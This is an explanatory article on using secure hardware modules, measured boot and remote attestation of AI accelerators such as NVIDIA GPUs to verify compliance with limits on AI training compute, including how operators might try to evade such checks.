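# Secure modules, remote attestation and tamper-resistant logs for governing AI hardware

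## What are secure modules, and why would anyone govern AI through them?

A secure module is a small protected component, in or beside a larger chip, that holds secret keys and performs security functions separately from the main processor. Such modules are common. iPhones use one to block unauthorised applications, many video games rely on one in the player's computer to prevent cheating, and Google uses similar hardware to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives these examples in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) to argue that the chips that train AI models should have similar modules. Governments could then check where those chips are and whether their owners follow agreed rules.

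Secure modules might let a company or a state show that it follows a rule on AI training without handing over its models or data. But engineers built most commercial security hardware to protect owners and customers from outsiders. In AI governance, the party under suspicion is often the chip's owner, who has physical access to it.

### The hardware and the cryptography

Companies train large AI models on *accelerators*, chips specialised for doing many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Examples include Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Each accelerator uses *high-bandwidth memory*, which is fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. An ordinary processor, the *host CPU*, sends work to the accelerator and handles storage. A large model has too many *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) to fit in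 one accelerator's memory, so operators split them into shards and place one on each chip, as Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for checking compliance with rules on AI training. A module on a single chip can therefore access only part of the model.

High-bandwidth memory is *volatile*, which means it loses its contents when the power goes off. *Non-volatile memory*, such as flash memory and one-time fuses, keeps its contents without power. Flash memory can be rewritten. One-time fuses are microscopic links that a manufacturer burns to store a value permanently, so they suit a key that should last as long as the chip. A module that keeps records for later inspection needs either non-volatile memory or a trusted machine elsewhere to which it can send them.

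Secure modules rely mainly on two cryptographic tools. The first is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. Suppose an operator keeps a file *x* private but gives an inspector its hash, *h* = H(*x*). If the inspector later asks for the file, the operator has to produce *x* itself, because it can't find another file that matches *h*. The hash therefore commits the operator to the file without disclosing it, provided that the contents are hard to guess.

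A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature does not show that the message is true. An attacker who extracts a chip's private key can sign any message as that chip.

Signatures also control which software a chip runs. *Firmware* is the low-level code that starts and manages a device. Under *secure boot*, a small unchangeable program checks the signature on the firmware before running it, the firmware checks the next piece of software, and so on up the chain. Every later check assumes that the first link, the hardware and initial code called the *root of trust*, works correctly. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains that the chain starts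 in hardware because a malicious program, if asked, can also claim to be genuine.

Secure boot alone does not stop an owner from reinstalling old firmware with a known flaw, because the old firmware still has a valid signature. This is called *rollback*. The usual defence is a *monotonic counter*, a stored number that can only increase. The device rejects any firmware whose version number is below the counter. Shavit points out that accelerators would need this protection if chipmakers had already signed firmware without the monitoring functions that a new rule requires. An owner might also roll back stored records by restoring an earlier copy of the memory, which would remove recent entries.

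### Modules and trusted execution environments

Some secure modules are separate chips, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) found in many PCs, which is the best known. OpenTitan is a newer open-source root of trust that Google developed with several partners. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that the first OpenTitan chip, made by the Taiwanese firm Nuvoton, was on sale inside Chromebooks. Other modules are blocks within a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* documentation describes one such block, a root of trust that chip designers can build into data-centre CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* slides (2025). Google uses both designs, building Caliptra into larger chips and OpenTitan into its separate Titan security chips.

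A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a mode of the main processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Cloud companies sell it as *confidential computing*, so that customers can process sensitive data on machines they do not own. A TEE can hold a customer's whole workload, whereas a secure module protects keys and runs a few small programs. The two should be used together, because a TEE's isolation offers little protection unless a root of trust has checked the firmware that sets it up.

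| Component | Where it sits | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate secure module | Its own chip on the circuit board | Stores keys, checks software | TPM, OpenTitan |
| On-die root of trust | A block inside a larger chip | Gives the chip an identity, measures and reports its firmware | Caliptra |
| TEE on the host CPU | A mode of the processor | Isolates a whole virtual machine | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
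| TEE on the accelerator | A mode of the GPU | Protects AI computation on the GPU | Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, from the H100 |

TEEs have a mixed record against attacks. Researchers repeatedly broke Intel's older SGX technology with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls its history "cautionary".

### Who is checking whom

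Shavit calls the two parties the *Prover*, which operates the chips and wants to show that it is following a rule, and the *Verifier*, which checks the Prover's claims. Within one country, the Prover might be an AI company and the Verifier a regulator that can fine or prosecute it. Between countries, both may be governments. Shavit cites the START arms treaties as a precedent, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in return for certainty that the United States was observing the same limits.

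How secure the hardware has to be depends on what sort of cheat the Verifier fears. Shavit assumes a *covert adversary*, a Prover that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. The idea comes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. As the essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains, such a Prover stays honest when

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of detection, *L* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating. Imperfect hardware can satisfy this condition if the penalty is heavy. In a treaty, though, the size of *L* is a political matter, and a state that expects a decisive advantage from one forbidden model may put *G* very high.

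An *overt adversary* does not care whether tampering is discovered. The standard case is a smuggler who has already moved chips to a forbidden country. Packaging that shows when it has been opened does not deter someone whom no inspector will ever visit, so the chip itself has to resist the attack or stop working. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) similarly distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and suggests that tamper-evident devices could be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible.

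Against either kind of adversary, a module could serve the Verifier in four ways:

- It could *identify* the chip, using a unique key that the Verifier can match to a register of chips sold.
- It could *attest* the chip's software, by signing a report of what the chip has loaded. This is remote attestation.
- It could *record* activity for a later inspection. Shavit suggests saving occasional copies of the weights in memory.
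- It could *refuse* to let the chip run, for instance when its firmware is out of date or its licence has expired.

Proposals often conflate identification, attestation, recording and refusal, but these functions differ a good deal in what they require of the owner. The first three produce evidence, and people must then decide what to do about it. Refusal needs no such decision at the time, and it lets whoever issues the licences disable someone else's computers. For that reason, Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since many states would not accept it. The evidence has weaknesses too. A log means little unless the Verifier knows that the proper logging firmware was running, and the Verifier can't rely on a report about firmware unless the key that signed it belongs to a known, genuine chip.

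### Why chips, and not data or algorithms

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or *compute*. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the most governable of these inputs. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, and only about 140 data centres of the size class used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. The number and speed of chips are easy to measure. Very few firms make them, and most of the most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara,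 Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave almost all other computers unaffected.

All this helps a government find the chips, but it gives much less information about what the chips are doing. As Shavit observes, training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and the two differ at most in code and data. Nor can a government distinguish AI training from climate simulation by metering electricity. Existing rules rely instead on developers' own figures. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking the number. Secure modules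 are a proposed way to provide one.

Even perfect modules would miss a lot of AI development and use. Shavit concedes that hundreds of thousands of accelerators were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and that once a model is trained, others can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Compute is also an unreliable proxy for capability. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and Ansari lists ways to raise a model's abilities while staying under a training threshold, such as transferring skills from a larger model or spending more computation when the model answers questions. Training methods that need little communication between sites also make large clusters less essential, and start-ups have already used such methods for models of up to 10 billion parameters. The case for monitoring chips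 is strongest for the biggest training runs, for as long as those runs need many accelerators in close communication.

### How the proposal developed

Shavit's design had three parts: firmware that logs limited traces of each chip's activity, records the operator can use to explain those traces, and supply-chain tracking to prevent anyone from amassing undeclared chips. The design applied equally to national regulation and to a treaty.

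Export controls soon gave the idea a narrower and more immediate use. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on selling AI chips to China and, according to CNAS, asked for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large models. Chips with such features might then be exempt from the restrictions. Two reports followed in January 2024. One, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, examined licences that a chip needs to run at full speed, and a "Fixed Set" scheme that would allow fast communication only within a preauthorised group of chips, so that buyers could not combine them into a larger training cluster.

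CNAS, in *Secure, Governable Chips*, sketched a more general architecture. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would include a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, where one was required, a current operating licence, and would block the chip from operating if a check failed. The approved software could enforce limits on use and support remote attestation. Compulsory updates can introduce new rules and also stop an owner from keeping a version with a known security hole. CNAS judged that existing chips already had some of these components and estimated that leading firms could supply the rest in 18 months to four years, with physical security as the hardest part. Ansari cites a further four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

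Both January reports dealt mainly with one government's controls. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or *flexHEG*, applied the idea to agreements among rivals. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for a check that nobody could bypass, even by sophisticated physical tampering, and for rules that several parties would set together and could change later. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a design in which an open-source processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Any attempt to open the enclosure would permanently disable the accelerator. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) later made disablement and the automatic enforcement of rules optional, so that an owner could use the hardware just to back up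 claims about its own work. They were confident that some version was feasible, though they expected early ones to compromise on security.

Progress since then has been uneven. In April 2026 Ansari rated the readiness of 20 governance mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most still required research and development. These included on-chip metering of computation and proof of how a model was trained.

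### An operator with 100,000 accelerators

An operator might own 100,000 H100s and promise not to train any model with more than 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations. This fleet size is realistic, since O'Gara and colleagues say frontier developers typically use more than 100,000 such chips. The limit is the amount Shavit projects for training a trillion-parameter model with the recipe Google DeepMind used for Chinchilla. It is a little above the 10²⁶ operations at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report.

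Shavit assumes an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, the whole fleet could perform 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations a day and reach the limit in about 15 days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed; at 40% of peak, the fleet would take about 37 days. If the operator used a tenth of its chips and left the rest on legitimate work, a forbidden run would take about five months at peak speed.

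The Verifier could not detect the breach from the size of the fleet or its electricity bill, because the same chips might be serving customers or training a dozen permitted models. Counting each chip's operations would not be enough either, because the promise limits the total computation used for a *model*, and an operator could stop a run just below the limit, save the weights, and resume later under another name. The Verifier would need to know which computations across all 100,000 chips belong to the same model, and the operator would want to show this without revealing its weights, data or code.

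## How does a chip prove to a distant party what it is and what software it runs?

The Verifier would begin checking the operator's 100,000 accelerators with *remote attestation*. It sends each chip a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes of its firmware. The Verifier checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip and compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

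Most uses of remote attestation are unrelated to AI governance. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. In one of its examples, a company wants to keep compromised laptops off its network. In another, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model to a customer's device only after checking that the device will keep the model secret.

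### A key for each chip

Attestation depends on a unique secret that the manufacturer gives each chip at the factory, typically by burning it into one-time fuses. The chip derives a private signing key from this secret, and the manufacturer issues a *certificate*, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to one of its chips. Manufacturers usually sign these certificates with a few intermediate keys, which they certify with their most important key, the *root key*, so that the root key can stay offline. A Verifier that has the root's public key can check every signature in this *certificate chain*, from the root down to the chip.

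The factory can generate the secret elsewhere and copy it onto the chip, or the chip can generate its own. Copying is riskier. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the factory has to protect the generator and the whole path to the chip, and if it encrypts the secret on the way, it has to protect the encryption key too. At some point the protection may depend on physical security, such as locked doors. A chip that generates its own secret never has to reveal it, but the factory must still certify the right public key. An attacker who could insert their own public key into the production line would obtain a valid certificate for a chip that does not exist.

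### Measuring the software

The key identifies the chip. To identify the software, the chip hashes each piece of firmware or configuration before using it. These hashes are called *measurements*. Each piece of firmware measures the next before starting it, in the same sequence as secure boot. This process, called *measured boot*, lets any firmware run and keeps a record of it, whereas secure boot refuses unapproved firmware. Many devices do both.

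The record has to be somewhere that later software cannot alter, or malicious firmware would simply replace its own measurement with a good one. A Trusted Platform Module, for example, has special registers that software can't write to directly. Software can only *extend* them:

new = H(old || H(component))

The symbol || means joining two strings end to end. The register starts at zero after a reset, and each component that loads changes it.

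Real hashes are too long to follow easily, so this example uses a toy hash. Let H be the remainder after division by 997, written with three digits. Suppose a bootloader, a kernel and a driver have the hashes 412, 235 and 781, and an attacker then alters the kernel, which changes its hash to 590.

| Component | Register in the approved boot | Register with the altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 | 000 |
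| Bootloader | H(000412) = 412 | H(000412) = 412 |
| Kernel | H(412235) = 474 | H(412590) = 829 |
| Driver | H(474781) = 209 | H(829781) = 277 |

The register ends at 277 instead of 209, even though the driver is the same. The loading order also matters, so if the approved driver loaded before the approved kernel, the register would end at 304.

Because the altered kernel measures the driver, it could also try to supply a false driver hash that brings the register back to 209. With the toy hash this is easy, since H(829713) = 209 and the kernel only has to supply 713. With SHA-256, an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find such a value, far more than any computer could make. The kernel also cannot remove its own entry, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel started.

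The Verifier cannot tell from a single final value which component changed. Computers with a TPM therefore usually also send a list of the individual hashes, and the Verifier repeats the extensions to check that the list produces the signed value. NVIDIA's GPUs instead return a set of numbered measurements, which the Verifier can check separately.

Nothing measures the first code that runs, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it. Birkholz and colleagues define a root of trust as a component like this, for which the device produces no evidence. They also warn that a TPM does not gather measurements itself. It stores and signs the values another component supplies, even if they are wrong.

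### Keys that depend on the firmware

The *Device Identifier Composition Engine* (DICE), a specification from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, goes further and makes a chip's keys depend on its measurements. Call the fused secret *U* and the successive layers of firmware L₀, L₁ and so on. At start-up, code in the chip's read-only memory computes

S₀ = F(*U*, H(L₀)),

where F is a one-way function, so that nobody can work back from S₀ to *U*. The code passes S₀ to L₀ and blocks all access to *U* until the next reset. L₀ then measures L₁ and computes S₁ = F(S₀, H(L₁)), which it passes on before erasing S₀. Each layer ends up with a secret that depends on the fused value and on all the firmware up to that point.

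The layers use these secrets to make signing keys. L₀ derives the chip's identity key from S₀, and the manufacturer certifies that key at the factory. L₀ also makes a signing key for L₁ and a certificate that contains L₁'s measurement. If an attacker alters L₁, L₀ will still issue a certificate, but it will contain the altered code's measurement, so the Verifier can reject it. If an attacker alters L₀, the chip will derive a different identity key, which the manufacturer has never certified.

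This design makes it easier to recover from a bug. If version 1 of L₁ leaks its signing key, the chip gives version 2 a different key because its hash is different, and the Verifier can stop accepting the old key. The chip does not need to go back to the factory, as long as the attacker never reached S₀ or *U*.

### Who does what

RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) names the roles in an attestation, which is useful because the same company often plays several of them.

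| RATS role | Task | With an NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The GPU and its host |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | NVIDIA, through its certificates |
| Reference Value Provider | Publishes the expected measurements | NVIDIA |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence | NVIDIA's online service or someone's own software |
| Relying Party | Acts on the result | A customer or regulator |

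RATS uses "Verifier" more narrowly than Shavit does. In RATS, a regulator that examines the evidence itself is both Verifier and Relying Party. If the regulator accepts NVIDIA's result instead, it is only a Relying Party, and NVIDIA makes the technical judgement. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which covers its networking products, describes the company as both Endorser and Reference Value Provider, and says this helps others build their own verifiers.

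The evidence can reach a verifier in two ways. In the *passport* model, the device's owner sends the evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to whoever needs it, such as a regulator (the Relying Party). In the *background-check* model, the owner gives the evidence to the Relying Party, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model reveals less to a regulator, which sees only the result. But the owner might present that result long after changing the firmware, so the regulator needs a way to tell that the result is recent.

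### Making sure the report is recent

The Verifier's random number, or *nonce*, prevents an operator from saving one good report, installing different firmware and sending the same report every time. The nonce has to be unpredictable, because an operator that could guess future nonces could collect signed reports in advance.

A chip could instead date its report with a signed timestamp, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock and would have to take the time from an outside source they can't trust. Alternatively, a central service could send the same changing marker to every device. The Verifier would then not have to track a separate nonce for each chip, but an attacker who controls delivery could keep a device on an old marker. A computer can easily track 100,000 nonces, so nonces seem the better choice for a fleet like the operator's.

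A nonce shows only that the chip *signed* the report recently. The measurements may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues suggest adding two intervals and comparing the sum with a limit *T*:

(*t*(check) − *t*(nonce)) + (*t*(sign) − *t*(measure)) < *T*

The Verifier times the first interval on its own clock and the chip times the second on its own, so the two clocks need not agree. Suppose an H100 last started 40 days ago and the Verifier checks its report three seconds after sending the nonce. The signature is at most three seconds old, but the boot measurements are 40 days old. If *T* is one day, the report fails and the operator has to restart the chip. The chip supplies the 40-day figure, so the Verifier can rely on this check only as far as it can trust the software that keeps the time.

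### How a host queries a GPU

A Verifier usually reaches a GPU through its host computer. The host can use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to query components about their identity and firmware. The industry association DMTF publishes SPDM, most recently as version 1.4 of the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). SPDM has since also become an international standard, published as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

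| SPDM command | What the host obtains |
|---|---|
| GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES, NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | A common version, a list of features, and agreed hash and signature methods |
| GET_DIGESTS, GET_CERTIFICATE | Hashes of the device's certificate chains, then a full chain |
| CHALLENGE | A signature over a nonce, which shows that the device holds the private key |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS | The firmware measurements, with a signature and nonce if the host asks for them |

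According to the documentation of OpenPRoT, an open-source root-of-trust project, the SPDM specification requires only the commands in the first row and one for retrying a delayed answer. A product can therefore support SPDM without offering any attestation, so a rule requiring only "SPDM support" would achieve little.

In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user traced the attestation process on Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. A program on the host creates a nonce and gives it to NVIDIA's driver, which requests signed measurements from a control processor on the GPU. The program then collects the GPU's certificate, checks the certificate chain and the signature, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published values. The host could delay or drop the messages, but it can't alter the report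 without invalidating the signature.

### NVIDIA's checks, online and offline

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three online services that support this process. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies signed files of *reference values*, the measurements that approved firmware should produce. The Remote Attestation Service compares a GPU's evidence with these files and returns a signed result. The third service reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.

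The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 fields in the result for each GPU. Several record whether the report contains the right nonce, whether its signature is valid, and whether the firmware identifier in the chip's certificate matches the one in the report. Others concern the reference files, which NVIDIA signs separately for the driver and for the VBIOS, the firmware that a GPU stores in flash memory. The result also includes the outcome of the comparison, and whether secure boot and the GPU's debugging functions were on.

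Intel's attestation service can forward GPU evidence to NVIDIA's, and Intel (2026) gives an example for two GPUs of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. Both entries have the same nonce but different device identifiers. Secure boot is on, debugging is off, and all the measurements match. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so a Verifier using it would need 12,500 requests to check the operator's fleet once.

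Online checking gives NVIDIA information about its customers. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the Remote Attestation Service says that the service runs in an attested enclave, but also that NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU. If the service is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no result for a combined CPU and GPU check, and the nonce may expire before a later attempt succeeds. A regulator would have to decide in advance how to treat a missing result. Counting every gap as a violation would penalize honest operators for NVIDIA's outages, but if the regulator ignored gaps, a dishonest operator could hide violations by blocking its own network connection.

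An operator can also run the comparison on its own machines, but it still relies on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a program that collects and checks the evidence locally but fetches reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA also announced that all three services would require an access key from August 2025, so users need an NVIDIA account. Sites with no internet connection can use Trust Outpost, which stores copies of the reference and revocation data on the premises. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

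### What a valid report proves

Suppose that the Verifier sends a nonce to one of the operator's H100s and every check succeeds. As long as nobody has extracted the chip's key and the root of trust works properly, the Verifier now knows that:

- a chip with a certificate from NVIDIA signed the report after the Verifier sent the nonce
- when the chip took its measurements, the measured firmware and settings matched the values that NVIDIA had published for those versions
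- the chip reported that secure boot was on and debugging was off
- NVIDIA had not revoked the certificates, according to the latest revocation data that the Verifier has.

NVIDIA describes the purpose of attestation similarly, as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. Authenticity isn't enough for AI governance. If a rule requires firmware that logs training runs, NVIDIA's service would still approve authentic firmware that lacks the logging function. The Verifier therefore needs its own, shorter list of the versions that satisfy the rule.

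### What the report leaves unproved

The measurements describe software as it was when it loaded. If an attacker later exploits a bug to take control of the running firmware, the stored hashes do not change, and the chip keeps signing reports that pass verification. Restarting the chip clears the attack if it exists only in working memory, but an attacker who can exploit the bug reliably can repeat the attack after every restart.

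A matching hash shows that the code is identical to a file somebody approved, not that the code is any good. If that file contains a flaw, every chip that runs it has the flaw and still passes attestation. With closed firmware, outsiders have little chance of finding such flaws before an attacker does. The user on NVIDIA's forum asked whether anyone could reproduce the reference measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply offered no method.

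The same user also modified NVIDIA's driver on the host and expected the attestation to fail, because the GPU's report includes "driver" measurements. It still passed. The reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that these measurements cover the VBIOS, the state of the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself, which runs on the host CPU.

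A GPU's report therefore needs to be paired with one from the host. Intel says that GPU attestation alone is not a complete solution for confidential computing and recommends a combined check, in which the host's TEE attests its own software, including the driver, and the GPU attests its firmware. The host matters for governance because software on its CPU is, according to *Part II* of the flexHEG series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the most straightforward way for third parties to run checks on AI workloads. An operator could disable such software without changing the GPU's measurements.

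A report about firmware doesn't describe the work the chip has done, so the Verifier can't use it to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

### Which device answered?

A valid report shows that it came from some genuine chip, but the Verifier usually wants to check a particular one. In a *relay attack*, an operator hides a modified server by having it forward the Verifier's nonce to an unmodified machine and return that machine's report. Every signature is valid and the nonce is correct, but the report describes the wrong machine.

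A register of chips solves part of the problem. Birkholz and colleagues note that a manufacturer's endorsement may cover all its devices, so a company that wants to admit only its own laptops must also check each device's identity. The Verifier could likewise keep a list of the operator's 100,000 chips by identity and demand a report from each. One untouched chip could not then produce the others' reports, because it has only its own key.

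The register does not protect what comes after the report. If the Verifier next asks for the chip's activity log, the modified server could stop forwarding messages and send a log of its own invention. To prevent this, the attested software creates a new key pair for the conversation and the chip includes a hash of the public key in its report:

signature = Sign(chip's private key, nonce || measurements || H(session public key))

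The Verifier then accepts only messages that use the session key. The modified server can copy the report, but it lacks the session's private key, so it cannot read messages to the attested chip or forge replies. The same idea works with TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. Birkholz and colleagues mention putting the attestation evidence in the certificate that a device presents when it opens a TLS connection.

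This protection depends on where the session key is kept. Birkholz and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a device sends unsigned evidence over a protected channel, and their conditions also apply here. The key has to belong to the environment that collected the measurements, only that environment may use it, and something trustworthy has to keep it secret. If the approved software had a command for exporting its session keys, the operator could give them to the modified server and the binding would offer no protection. The host and GPU need a secure link for the same reason. They exchange keys to encrypt it, and a tampered driver could expose those keys, which is another reason to attest the host.

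Session binding works very well for a cloud customer, who encrypts data with a key that only the attested machine holds and so decides where the data goes. A regulator is in a weaker position, because the operator decides where to run its training jobs. Even if the regulator is certain that a log came from an attested chip, the operator could be training a forbidden model on other hardware that never appears in any report.

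### When a key is no longer trustworthy

If a private key is stolen, the manufacturer can announce that it no longer stands behind the key's certificate, which is called *revocation*. NVIDIA's service reports the status of any certificate NVIDIA has issued as "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Birkholz and colleagues make the party that verifies a report responsible for checking the whole chain of certificates for revocation.

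Revocation responses also need protection against replay. Otherwise, an operator could save a "good" response and present it after NVIDIA had revoked the certificate. NVIDIA's results therefore record whether the revocation service returned the right nonce and a valid signature. The sample command in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* turns both checks off, which may be fine for testing the connection, but a regulator should keep them on.

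Revocation matters more than usual because the certificates last so long. In Intel's example, the certificates for the two GPUs expire on December 31, 9999. Unless NVIDIA revokes the matching certificate, a stolen key remains useful for as long as anyone accepts that generation of chip.

The number of chips a revocation affects depends on the certificate's place in the chain. If NVIDIA revokes a single chip's certificate, only that chip fails attestation. If the company loses control of an intermediate key, it has to revoke a certificate on which many genuine chips depend, and they all fail at once. A chip with a revoked certificate keeps working. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises owners to stop using a device with a revoked certificate chain and obtain a replacement, but an operator that no longer cares about attestation can ignore this advice.

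Another problem is that a site without an internet connection may have out-of-date revocation data. NVIDIA's software lets a developer choose how long to keep a revocation response, according to its *OCSP Client* documentation. With a limit of 30 days, a Verifier might accept a stolen key for up to a month after NVIDIA revoked it.

A nonce shows that the chip signed a report after the Verifier issued the nonce, but not how long after. Someone who steals the chip's key today could sign a new report with a nonce from last year and pass it off as an old one. The Verifier should therefore record when each report arrives, so that it can still trust those it received before the theft.

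### Keeping the reference values up to date

Every firmware update changes the measurements and so requires new reference values. NVIDIA publishes a separate signed file for each product and firmware version. An IETF wiki page examines the file for one firmware version of the ConnectX-7, an NVIDIA network card that uses DICE and SPDM. The file contains four SHA-512 hashes and a fifth value that appears to be a configuration version number. The certificate for the file's signature is valid for 15 years, until the end of 2039.

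A genuine file for old firmware is still genuine after somebody finds a bug in that firmware, so the old version could pass the comparison for years. The Verifier therefore has to set a minimum version and raise it after each important security fix. This is the same defence against rollback that a monotonic counter provides inside the chip. The Verifier also has to allow time for updates, because an operator can't restart 100,000 accelerators in the middle of a training run on the day a fix appears. Until the operator installs the fix, the chips are running firmware with a publicly known weakness.

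Genuine chips can also fail attestation. NVIDIA introduced a repair for some Hopper GPUs that permanently switches off faulty memory channels by burning fuses. The repaired GPUs worked normally, but the chip's measurements include those fuses, and older versions of the driver did not recognise the new values, so the GPUs began to fail attestation. NVIDIA explained that the failures were not a security problem and told customers to install driver version 550.127.05 or later. If one in a thousand of the operator's 100,000 chips had undergone this repair, the Verifier would have seen 100 false signs of tampering.

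## What can today's AI chips attest about a training run or a deployed model?

An attestation report describes a chip's firmware, but the Verifier wants to know what work the chip has done. The usual way to link the report to the work is to run the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Attestation shows that a known program is running there, and the program hashes its inputs and outputs and signs the hashes with a key that only the TEE holds. An operator could use the signed record to show that certain weights came from certain code and data, without revealing any of them. However, a frontier training run uses thousands of chips, so the usefulness of this method depends heavily on how many chips one TEE can contain.

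### How many GPUs fit in one TEE

NVIDIA brought confidential computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation. The TEE starts on the host, where an Intel or AMD processor isolates a *confidential virtual machine*. The GPU then joins the virtual machine. It blocks outside access to the protected part of its memory and sets up an encryption key with the driver. The processor does not let the GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the GPU and the virtual machine exchange encrypted data through a shared area called a *bounce buffer*. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) say in the company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, that existing GPU programs should run this way without changes.

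NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs have a confidential computing mode called *Protected PCIe*, in which one virtual machine controls all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs. To improve performance, NVIDIA left traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, unencrypted. In April 2026 Ansari wrote, citing a 2024 flexHEG report, that GPU confidential computing did not yet support more than one GPU. This was out of date, because the August 2025 edition of the white paper already listed Protected PCIe as supported.

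Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs, but customers had to wait for the feature. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 listed the eight-GPU mode only for Hopper. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a reply promised it for a later release, and a user eventually confirmed that it worked on eight-GPU B200 servers with driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists it for B200 and B300 servers. According to the same page, every GPU on a host must be in confidential mode and belong to a single virtual machine, so NVIDIA does not support splitting one server between attested and unattested work.

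Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the TEE to a whole rack. In a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs form one security domain, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. NVIDIA calls this the first rack-scale TEE and has announced that the platform is moving into full production.

| NVIDIA platform | GPUs in one TEE | TEEs needed for 100,000 GPUs | Traffic between GPUs |
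|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard confidential mode | 1 | 100,000 | Not applicable |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | 12,500 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, B200 and B300 servers | 8 | 12,500 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,389 | Within the rack's TEE |

Many large clusters are missing from this table. NVIDIA also sells Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72, which it says are used in many of today's largest AI deployments. Those racks use its older Grace CPU. NVIDIA's comparison of Grace and Vera lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera. Without a TEE on the host, the GPUs have no confidential virtual machine to join.

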